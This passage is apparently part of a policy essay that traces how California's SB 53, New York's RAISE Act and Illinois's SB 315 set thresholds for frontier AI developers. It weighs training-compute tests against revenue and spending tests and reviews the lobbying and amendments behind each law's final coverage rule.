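Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. Regulators can judge a drug itself because the manufacturer can rarely do anything to make it more dangerous once it has left the factory. A failure inside a bank, however, can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. A rule about the properties of models would not deal with any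 of these.

Models can also be more dangerous when used together. In one of their examples, a developer has a powerful autonomous model with no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has such information. Each might pass a test on its own, even though the two together pose a serious risk.

With a company-wide law, lawmakers also don't have to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and adapt their systems, so a law that requires a disclosure for every new model must specify which changes count as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the company report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it has found in its systems, and report major decisions in between.

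These are good reasons to impose duties on the whole company, but they don't require a threshold based on its size. A law could apply to any developer that has trained one model with more than 10^26 FLOP and then regulate everything that developer does. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say it could be a sensible intermediate step. To justify replacing the compute threshold, they also need to show that it covers the wrong developers.

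### How training compute lost some of its link to danger

Compute used to be a better guide because, for several years, developers improved their models mainly by making pre-training larger. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that larger pre-training runs required scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators could see which companies were doing them. "Scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, also gave regulators a rough idea of how well the resulting model would perform.

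Reasoning at run time weakened that link. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that such a model does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. The extra computing happens when someone uses the model, so it isn't included in a threshold based on training compute. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

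The simplest way to use more computing at run time is to have the model try repeatedly. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 5 percent of its attempts, and a user can test each attack. The chance that at least one of 60 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent, with no change in the model's training compute.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. The second model would then be ten times below even the European threshold. These numbers are illustrative rather than measured. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which using orders of magnitude more compute at run time replaced some training compute, though the best balance varied with model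 size and task difficulty.

Repeated attempts, however, help most when answers are easy to check, as they often are in software but usually aren't in laboratory biology. The user must also pay for the extra computing each time, whereas a developer pays for training once. Larger models also benefit from thinking longer, so a compute threshold may still identify the most capable models while missing smaller ones that have become dangerous.

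Reinforcement learning after pre-training causes a different problem. The model attempts tasks, a system scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When governments first adopted compute thresholds, pre-training was generally thought to take about 99 percent of the training budget. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers thought later training took 10 to 20 percent, and many expected its share to grow.

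A law can count the computing used for reinforcement learning, and SB 53 does. Ball and Ramakrishnan use "training compute" to mean only the computing done before reinforcement learning, which makes compute thresholds seem to miss more than California's does. But counting all the computing doesn't fully solve the problem, because an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more ability than one used for pre-training. Suppose one model has only 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, while another has 7 × 10^25 of pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. The second may well be better at hacking, but only the first crosses 10^26.

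With distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples generated by its R1 model to train existing models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) records. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

By a rough calculation, this training takes less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb is that training uses six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. If the examples average 5,000 tokens, the full set contains 4 billion tokens. One pass through it with the 32-billion-parameter model then takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion operations, or about 8 × 10^20.

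The smaller model's total should also include its original pre-training. But the computing used to train R1, the source of much of the smaller model's new ability, counts only toward R1. The EU's approach counts computing used to generate synthetic data, so it would add the computing used to write the 800,000 examples, but not the computing used to train the model that wrote them.

Even how to count training compute is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer that restarts a failed run must count the compute it lost, and what happens if a deployed model keeps learning. They also ask how to treat a model whose efficient design came from another AI system that the law already covers. Legislators could answer each question, but two states might answer differently, and the same model would be covered in one and not the other.

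### What company size misses

Distillation is at least as serious a problem for company-size thresholds as for compute thresholds. A firm that copies abilities from someone else's model can use little training compute, spend little on research and have no revenue. A rule based on spending would cover o1-mini, because OpenAI is a large company, but would miss a comparable model from a small company.

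If a law covers only developers that meet both a compute threshold and a company-size threshold, adding the size threshold can only exempt developers. The arguments about run-time reasoning and distillation therefore support replacing the compute threshold with a size threshold, or covering developers that meet either one. They don't support exempting small firms, which was Anthropic's main aim in proposing a size threshold. That exemption depends on the separate claim that small firms' models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

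The expert working group that Newsom convened after his veto had questioned this claim three weeks before Anthropic's proposal. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), it called generic developer-based thresholds "generally undesirable". The group pointed to DeepSeek as evidence that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model, and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might look small by conventional measures such as headcount. It also worried that such thresholds could cover a huge company from another industry that is only exploring AI.

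The same working group advised lawmakers to match a threshold to its purpose, and said that revenue or headcount might suit a law meant to protect start-ups. Anthropic proposed its revenue threshold for that purpose. The two differ on how safe it is to leave small developers out.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if highly dangerous capabilities spread to companies behind the frontier. They say they have no very good answer for regulating those companies, and suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. They would still regulate the largest developers separately, because the most advanced systems may bring risks that cheaper ones don't.

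Revenue is a particularly poor measure of danger because it depends only on what customers pay. One company could earn $300 million from a mediocre chatbot, while another earns nothing from a far more capable model that it uses internally. A developer that lets anyone download its model for free may also have little revenue.

Companies might also arrange their accounts to stay below a threshold, for example by dividing research among several subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be conspicuous in an industry with so few frontier developers. This is a convincing answer to the problem of sham subsidiaries. SB 53 similarly counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates.

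Even honest accounting choices can determine whether a company meets a threshold. If a laboratory spends $1.2 billion on computing and assigns a quarter of it to serving customers, its research spending is $900 million, which is below Anthropic's example threshold. Reported revenue can also vary when a laboratory sells through a cloud company. If customers pay $120 million and the cloud company keeps a quarter, the laboratory may report $120 million or $90 million, depending on which company counts as the seller. Auditors have much more experience with these disputes than with counting training operations.

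Revenue thresholds can also take effect too late. A company can estimate its training compute in advance, but it knows its annual revenue only after the year ends, and a new laboratory might release a dangerous model before its first year above the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan try to close this gap by including companies that plan to spend $1 billion, although outsiders would have trouble checking a private budget.

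### What the spending test adds

The spending test covers a laboratory that has plenty of investors' money but few customers, which was a realistic case in 2025. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives an estimate that OpenAI had spent over $5 billion on research and development in the previous year, roughly 150 percent of its revenue. The same paper puts xAI's valuation at $80 billion, about 800 times its last annual revenue. This implies revenue of about $100 million, which is Anthropic's example threshold.

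With only a revenue test, a few million dollars in sales could have decided whether the law covered xAI. A competitor that trained equally capable models but sold nothing would have been exempt. A spending test is based on what a company spends to build models, which is closer to the source of the risk than what it earns from them.

Anthropic's version would count either research or capital spending, which also helps because companies may record the cost of the same computing differently. A company that builds its own data centres records much of the cost as capital spending, while one that rents the computing for experiments may record it as research.

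But Anthropic's example did not limit the $1 billion to AI. A drug company could spend that much on research, or an electricity company on power stations, without training a language model. Anthropic's separate requirement that a company be developing frontier models would presumably exclude them. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead put the limit in the spending test itself, counting only research aimed at AI that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above a typical human level. This measures relevant spending better, though a developer could argue that its research was aimed at something narrower.

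### The defence of compute thresholds

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is a crude measure of danger. They recommend it as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, is the standard statement of this view. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls such thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Newsom's working group said in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that compute should not be used alone but may still be the most attractive cost measure, partly because monetary costs are hard to compare across developers.

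How accurate a threshold needs to be depends on what it triggers. Including some harmless models matters little if they only have to pass a quick test, but it matters more if they face expensive audits. Leaving out a dangerous model is harder to correct because the model never gets a closer look, and run-time reasoning and distillation make this mistake more likely.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds* reported no known models above 10^26 FLOP. Two months later, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts of 81 models above that level by the end of 2028 and 165 above the European threshold of 10^25. Anthropic's proposal handles this problem best, because a revenue or spending exemption would spare any start-ups that develop some of those models.

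Another option is to keep updating the threshold. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed that regulators and expert groups regularly review the EU threshold. They also proposed that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pre-training, which would give regulators more warning than any test of a finished model could. In Britain, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) favoured stricter duties for models trained with more compute, but expected that advances in reasoning models might require more attention to capabilities.

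The Center for Data Innovation would go further and have Congress ask a federal body to develop a capability-based definition and keep it current. Such a definition would address danger most directly, but it needs reliable tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outside assessors used different scoring methods and often did not state the criteria for passing. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Anthropic had included evaluation performance on its list in 2025 but did not suggest what score should count.

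Even some people who stress the weaknesses of compute thresholds still support using them. In September 2026, Ansari still considered training compute thresholds necessary as an early screen, but argued for additional rules on how companies run their models. In June 2026, Anthropic kept a compute test alongside revenue and spending tests, while warning that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

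## How did SB 53 arrive at its $500 million line?

SB 53 had no revenue test when Anthropic published its outline on 7 July 2025. Wiener had introduced the bill in January. The 27 March version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) described it, protected whistleblowers at AI companies and created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. On 8 July Wiener added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. It then mattered much more which developers the bill covered, and the legislature changed the criteria twice in two months.

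LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) supplies the legislative dates in this table.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Senate | Passes the early version, 37 to 0 |
| 7 July | Anthropic | Publishes its outline, with $100 million in revenue as an example threshold |
| 8 July | Wiener | Adds the main duties, with a compute threshold alone |
| 16–17 July | Assembly privacy committee | Adds annual revenue above $100 million |
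| August | OpenAI | Writes to Governor Newsom |
| 29 August–5 September | Assembly | Raises the revenue figure to $500 million and creates two tiers |
| 8 September | Anthropic | Endorses the bill |
| 12–13 September | Both houses | Assembly passes it 59 to 7; Senate agrees 29 to 8 |
| 29 September | Newsom | Signs it |

### From compute alone to $100 million

The 8 July text of SB 53 covered any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* pointed out that SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act also had a dollar threshold, but this bill did not.

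The bill's supporters saw no need for a revenue threshold. Its sponsors, including the advocacy groups Encode Justice and Secure AI Project, told the Assembly that the bill would not burden smaller companies. According to a finding in the draft, the compute threshold matched the current frontier and "captures only highly resourced developers". The drafters therefore had existing companies in mind, whereas a year earlier Orrick had known of no disclosed model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

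Eight days later, Wiener accepted a second threshold. In its analysis for the 16 July hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the governor's working group, which had said that compute thresholds, if used at all, might work best as a cheap first filter. The committee wrote that, "in response to these concerns", a developer would also need annual gross revenue above $100 million to count as large. It noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned this figure, cited the company's post in a footnote, and said the change would spare smaller start-ups undue burdens. The amended bill also dropped the finding that a compute threshold alone covered only well-resourced developers.

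The committee's first reason doesn't support the change very well. A first filter picks out developers for closer examination, and the natural next step is to examine their models. A revenue test instead excludes some developers without anyone looking at what they have built. The working group's report gave the committee a reason to be dissatisfied with compute, but it also warned against general thresholds based on developer size, so it hardly supports choosing revenue.

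The second reason is better, because the working group had accepted that revenue might suit a law designed to protect start-ups. But the exemption could help only an unusual start-up, one that had raised enough money for a training run of 10^26 operations, which might cost around $100 million, and still had annual sales below $100 million.

### Did Anthropic cause the July change?

The 8 July text contained no revenue figure. Anthropic had published one, $100 million, on 7 July, and the committee adopted it on 16 July, naming the company as a source. Public evidence of influence is rarely stronger than this. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act had already used $100 million, but they applied it to the cost of training a model, and opponents of SB 53 had warned the committee against falling back on training cost as a second threshold.

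The evidence leaves some doubt about how much Anthropic changed the bill. The company had offered $100 million as an example for comment, in an outline addressed to Congress and the states generally, and the committee's July register of supporters and opponents does not list the company. The committee may already have wanted to exempt start-ups and simply used an available figure. In that case, Anthropic supplied the number and a respectable precedent, but the idea of an exemption came from elsewhere.

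The committee also adopted only half of Anthropic's suggestion, leaving out the $1 billion spending test without explaining why. A laboratory with little revenue and a large research budget was therefore exempt, however large its models.

### What the Assembly changed by September

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 29 August with amendments, which went into print on 2 September. Wiener amended it again on 5 September. The California Legislature's (2025) floor analysis of that text lists thirteen recent changes, including the rise in the line from $100 million to $500 million.

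The exact day the figure rose is uncertain. Another analysis from the California Legislature includes the $500 million figure but still uses "safety and security protocol" for a safety framework, a term the bill had dropped by 5 September. The higher figure was therefore probably already in the text printed on 2 September.

Under the July version of the bill, a developer that did not meet the revenue threshold had no duties. The September version applied some duties to every developer above the compute threshold and the rest only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. The table shows the effect on three hypothetical companies that each trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and have no affiliates.

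| Annual revenue | 8 July text | 17 July text | 5 September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Full duties | None | Light duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Light duties |
| $2 billion | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

Compared with the 17 July text, the new rule was less demanding for the middle company but brought the smallest one back under the law. Someone who follows only the revenue figure would wrongly conclude that coverage simply shrank.

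The drafters also changed whose revenue counts. The July amendment counted only the developer's own revenue, but the September text added the revenue of its affiliates. Suppose a retailer with $40 billion in sales owns a laboratory that earns $30 million. The laboratory would have fallen below the $100 million threshold in July, but it exceeds the $500 million threshold in the September text because the retailer's sales also count.

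The bill's coverage of smaller models also narrowed between July and September. In the July text, one training run above 10^26 FLOP brought all of a developer's foundation models within the bill, although the developer could exclude models that posed no material catastrophic risk if it explained how it did so. Ball and Ramakrishnan had called a similar approach, in which one large model triggers duties across the whole company, a sensible intermediate step. The September text limited the main duties to models that themselves exceed 10^26 FLOP. If a large laboratory distils its best model into a much smaller one, its safety framework no longer has to cover the smaller model.

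The whistleblower rules are an exception. In the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, they define catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model. A safety employee at a covered developer is therefore protected from retaliation for reporting a serious danger, even if the danger comes from one of the developer's smaller models.

By September, the Assembly had also dropped independent audits. The July amendments had required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own frameworks. The auditors' summaries would have gone to the Attorney General. The committee had chosen 2030 to give an immature auditing industry time to grow.

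### Who can change the definition?

The July bill would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation every year, starting by January 2027. The committee expected that these regulations might use model capabilities or a developer's resources instead of compute. But the new definition could cover only "well-resourced large developers at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could only report this to the legislature and propose a response.

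Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a new law to change anything. The Attorney General has no power over the definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) overstates this process when it describes the definitions as "to be updated annually", since only the review is annual and the legislature may ignore the recommendations.

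The loss of the Attorney General's power to lower the compute threshold matters most if training becomes more efficient. Under the July bill, if a rich laboratory learned to build a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the Attorney General could have lowered the threshold by regulation to cover it. Now both houses and the governor would have to agree first. The Attorney General could not have covered a start-up with the same model under the July bill either, so the change made little difference for small developers.

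The working group's influence is clearest in the law's yearly review. The group had compared thresholds by how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how easy the relevant quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The statute sets very similar criteria for the review. The group had also pointed to the EU's AI Act, which lets regulators consider a model's users, data and test results as well as its compute. It urged policymakers to create ways to change "the metrics altogether" as well as the threshold values.

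The group's advice explains why SB 53 has a procedure for reviewing its thresholds. It doesn't explain why the Assembly took away the Attorney General's power to change them, since leaving that power with a regulator would have been closer to the advice. Dropping the audit requirement was also inconsistent with the group's report, in which it had called third-party risk assessment essential.

### What the opponents wanted

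The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explains the changes only in general terms, stating that the legislature narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It does not identify which opponent asked for which change.

In July, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, TechNet and the Insights Association opposed it unless amended. By September, the Business Software Association, the Consumer Technology Association and a Los Angeles business federation had joined the opponents. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

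The most detailed requests came from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, and many of the September changes match them:

- The coalition objected that the bill never defined a "frontier" model and treated all foundation models as if they were at the frontier. The September text defined the term and limited the main duties to frontier models.
- It said the Attorney General should not have unchecked authority to decide whom the law covers, and remarked that yearly review by a legislative committee might work better. The September text replaced the Attorney General's power with yearly advice to the legislature.
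- It objected to counting contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules, and proposed a separate term that would still have covered both groups. The legislature went further and removed contractors' protection.
- It asked that developers be allowed to rely on the model cards they already publish. The September text lets a developer include the required information in such a document.

This is good evidence that the trade associations shaped the bill, although others may have made the same requests in private. The coalition also asked for 60 days to correct a violation before the state could impose a penalty, but the law gives no such period.

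The same explanation does not fit the rise to $500 million. On coverage, the coalition mainly argued that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. It cited DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation could build a risky model. A higher revenue threshold makes this problem worse, because it gives more developers the lighter set of duties. In September the coalition repeated its complaint about the $500 million version, this time quoting the working group's warning against developer-level thresholds.

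The Chamber of Progress had objected to a threshold of $100 million in compute cost, which the 8 July text did not contain. The group wanted a test based on a model's capabilities and uses. Neither it nor the coalition asked for a higher revenue figure in the arguments the committee published.

The committee did explain that having two tiers let the bill put stricter duties on better-resourced developers while "all frontier developers remain subject to baseline transparency and reporting requirements". Because developers below the revenue threshold would still have some duties, the bill's supporters gave up less by raising it, and they may have offered a higher threshold to opponents as a concession. The sequence of drafts fits this account, but the committee does not describe such a bargain, and its reasons do not explain why the figure was $500 million instead of, say, $300 million.

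### What the developers wanted

Anthropic's endorsement on 8 September came too late to have caused the amendments. The company's letter of support describes features of the finished text, such as the requirement that developers confidentially give the state summaries of risks from models they use internally. The July bill would have made them publish those assessments. Anthropic praised the bill for focusing on large companies and exempting smaller ones that were less likely to build powerful models, which shows that it was content with the higher threshold. It may have discussed the figure with Wiener's office in August, but its published proposal still used a $100 million threshold.

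Anthropic also supported the law because, it argued in the letter, laboratories might otherwise face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A rule that binds Anthropic's main rivals eases that pressure and, according to the letter, requires Anthropic only to continue practices it already follows. The company therefore had a commercial interest in a law that covered every large competitor, but little need for one that covered small developers.

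In its August letter to Newsom, OpenAI instead asked California to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would not have changed the compute or revenue threshold.

SB 53 contains a narrow version of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules by following the federal ones. The clause was added between the July amendments and September, which is consistent with OpenAI's influence, but anyone worried about duplicate state and federal rules might have asked for it. It also covers only incident reporting, leaves out the European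 code, and lets the state decide which federal rules are good enough.

OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear in the committee's register of positions for July or September. Google and Meta both belonged to the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which signed the coalition's letters. Those letters are weak evidence of what either company would have accepted, but neither seems to have had much reason to work on the revenue figure, because both earned far more than $500 million a year and the increase did not help them. The changes to audits, penalties and smaller models mattered much more to companies of their size.

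The public record therefore links the $100 million figure to Anthropic and several of the September changes to the trade associations, but it does not link the $500 million figure to any particular party.

### The rule as enacted

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the law's obligations apply only to large frontier developers. Other frontier developers must still publish basic facts about new models, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. They must also tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

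These duties are less demanding than they sound. The July draft counted any theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, but the enacted text counts a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. A start-up whose best model is stolen by a foreign intelligence service may therefore have nothing to report until someone is injured or killed.

A large frontier developer must do all this and also publish and follow a safety framework. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Its report on each new model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It must also give safety staff a way to raise concerns anonymously.

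The tiers differ even more in penalties. The law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. If a smaller frontier developer fails to report an incident, the Attorney General would have to rely on another law. Employees at either kind of developer can still sue over retaliation.

The revenue test includes sales from any line of business. It is based on the preceding year, so a developer that first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in 2027. Unlike SB 1047's $100 million, the figure does not rise with inflation, so its real value will slowly fall. An owner's revenue counts if the owner controls the developer, but the statute does not specify what share of ownership amounts to control. Lawyers could dispute whether a large minority shareholder with special voting rights has control.

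A developer's later work on a model counts towards the 10^26 FLOP threshold, so a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. This is true even if the developer releases an early version and calls the improved one a new model. A company also becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26.

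The rule treats companies that fine-tune someone else's model differently. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and uses another 5 × 10^25 to fine-tune it. The definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing "the person has used, or intends to use", so on the most natural reading, the company has used only 5 × 10^25 FLOP and has no duties. Under the July amendment, which lacked this wording, the original training run might also have counted toward the company's total, and the company could have been covered if its revenue was high enough.

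SB 1047 would have been much stricter with such a company. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, its fine-tuning would have cost $50 million, enough to pass both of that bill's fine-tuning thresholds and trigger the full set of duties. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, so even very expensive changes to someone else's model can fall outside it.

The trade associations wanted an explicit provision that the original developer is not responsible for a version that an unrelated company has substantially modified. The statute has no such provision, but the only modifications it counts toward a model's compute total are those that "the developer applies", which suggests that an outsider's fine-tuning can't push the original developer over the compute threshold. It is less clear whether a developer already above the threshold must report an incident involving someone else's modified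 copy of its model.

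## What did developers ask for in the state bills that followed?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 12 June 2025, three months before California's SB 53 gained its $500 million revenue threshold. The RAISE Act's sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, wanted to identify large developers by how much they had spent on training. Governor Kathy Hochul replaced that test with California's revenue test, and Illinois adopted the revenue test in 2026.

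### New York's training-cost rule

The bill that passed in June, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed, used the same two figures and much the same method of pricing the computing, and New York's drafters apparently borrowed their rule from it.

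The rule also covered some smaller models. A model distilled from one that met both tests counted as a frontier model if it had similar capabilities and its own computing costs exceeded $5 million. SB 53 has no such clause.

A developer had duties only if it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The spending threshold made no difference to a company that had trained a large model from scratch, because one such model already cost more than $100 million, but it mattered for companies that only distilled other people's models. According to Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, the distillation clause was meant to keep companies like DeepSeek within the law. The text did this rather badly, because a company that had spent $8 million distilling an American laboratory's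 model, and nothing on other frontier models, would have been $92 million short of the threshold. The clause worked better against large laboratories, which could not take a capable model outside the law by distilling it into a smaller one.

Large developers had to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by crimes a model committed without meaningful human intervention. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers below the spending threshold had no duties.

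### What the opponents asked for

On 12 May, while the bill was still in the legislature, nine signatories, including the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, had written to legislative leaders to oppose it. In their letter, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), they objected to annual independent audits and to fines based on a company's computing budget and headcount. They also said the cost of compliance would fall hardest on "upstart" developers.

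The version that passed a month later had no audit requirement and capped fines at fixed amounts. Both changes match the letter's requests, though others may have asked for them too. The signatories also mocked an exemption for Empire AI, a state research project, asking why the bill should exempt any model if models were so dangerous. That exemption was also gone by June, but the final law restored it. The signatories did not propose a different coverage threshold.

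The AI Alliance (2025), which had also criticised SB 1047, objected to the threshold itself. In a letter of 10 June, it called the FLOP figure arbitrary and "a bad proxy for actual risk", because small, efficient models were already competing with the largest ones, but it did not suggest another measure. This is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it is a reason to cover more models, and the group wanted the bill to do less.

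Anthropic took no official position on the RAISE Act. Its co-founder Jack Clark complained that some key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill posed "a real risk to smaller companies", according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. In TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, Gounardes said this criticism "misses the mark" because he had written the bill to exclude small firms. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not reply to TechCrunch's requests for comment.

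Gounardes had the stronger argument if Clark meant the coverage rule, because a company that has spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models is small only compared with a company the size of Google. Clark may have meant the fines instead, since $10 million is a large sum for a laboratory with few customers.

After the bill passed, trade associations asked Hochul to veto it. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, sent on 17 June for NetChoice, Hedger (2025) argued that the bill would add to a "harmful patchwork" of state rules and would hold developers responsible for other people's misuse. CCIA (2025), the computer industry association that had signed the May letter, requested a veto the same day and also objected on the issue of misuse.

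They overstated the point about misuse. Under the June text, harm caused by another person was attributed to a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The act also gave private citizens no right to sue. The patchwork argument was more useful to the industry because it gave Hochul a reason to rewrite the bill without vetoing it.

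### Hochul's rewrite

In December 2025, according to Lapowsky, Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with SB 53's wording, with minimal changes. She then negotiated with the sponsors and signed the act on 19 December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that she reportedly signed the June version, on the understanding that lawmakers would approve her changes in the new year.

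The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the June text, including both training-cost tests and the distillation clause. It instead defines a frontier model by 10^26 FLOP alone and uses the $500 million revenue test from California's SB 53 to identify large frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the change as narrowing the group of large developers. That is true for laboratories that spend heavily on training but have little revenue. A company with $40 million in revenue and a $300 million training run would have had every duty under the June text, but now has only the lighter ones.

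The change can also widen coverage. Suppose computing costs fifty cents per 10^18 operations and a company trains its only large model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The run costs $75 million, so the June text would not have covered the company. Under the final law, the company has at least the lighter duties, and it has all the duties if its revenue exceeds $500 million. Such cases become more common as computing gets cheaper.

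The sponsors were unhappy to lose the cost test. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) lists it among the main components missing from the deal and notes that many AI developers raise millions or billions in venture capital while earning little or nothing. The cost test would also have covered Chinese companies, which generally have lower revenue. The deal dropped the ban on releasing unsafe models and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million.

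They won some things back. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the office at least every two years and share the office's running costs, so the revenue threshold also determines who pays for the regulator. The office may consider further reporting requirements, but the act does not expressly allow it to change the thresholds. From 2028, it can recommend changes to the law in its annual report.

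Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53, arguing that state bills should be uniform to give the industry certainty. Lapowsky's anonymous sources said that Hochul's first draft went further than Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, had sought, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. If they are right, the governor's office did not simply adopt the local industry's text.

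In June, Tech:NYC's *Statement After the Conclusion of the 2025 New York Legislative Session* (2025) warned that the RAISE Act and other bills would "squander" the state's position in AI. By December, its president, Samuels (2025), was calling alignment with California "a positive step" in *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support and asked for federal legislation. Both companies spoke after the deal, so their support shows that they could accept the revenue line, not that they had requested it.

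### Illinois adds audits

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law's coverage rule uses the same two tiers as California's, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

Under a new requirement that starts on 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent third party every year to check whether they are complying with the act and to assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). For a developer that qualifies later, the requirement starts 90 days after it qualifies. For example, if a company already training frontier models first passes $500 million in revenue in 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer at the start of 2029 and the audit requirement applies from around the start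 of April.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. Legislators in both states considered audit requirements but took them out. Illinois also has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing their reports.

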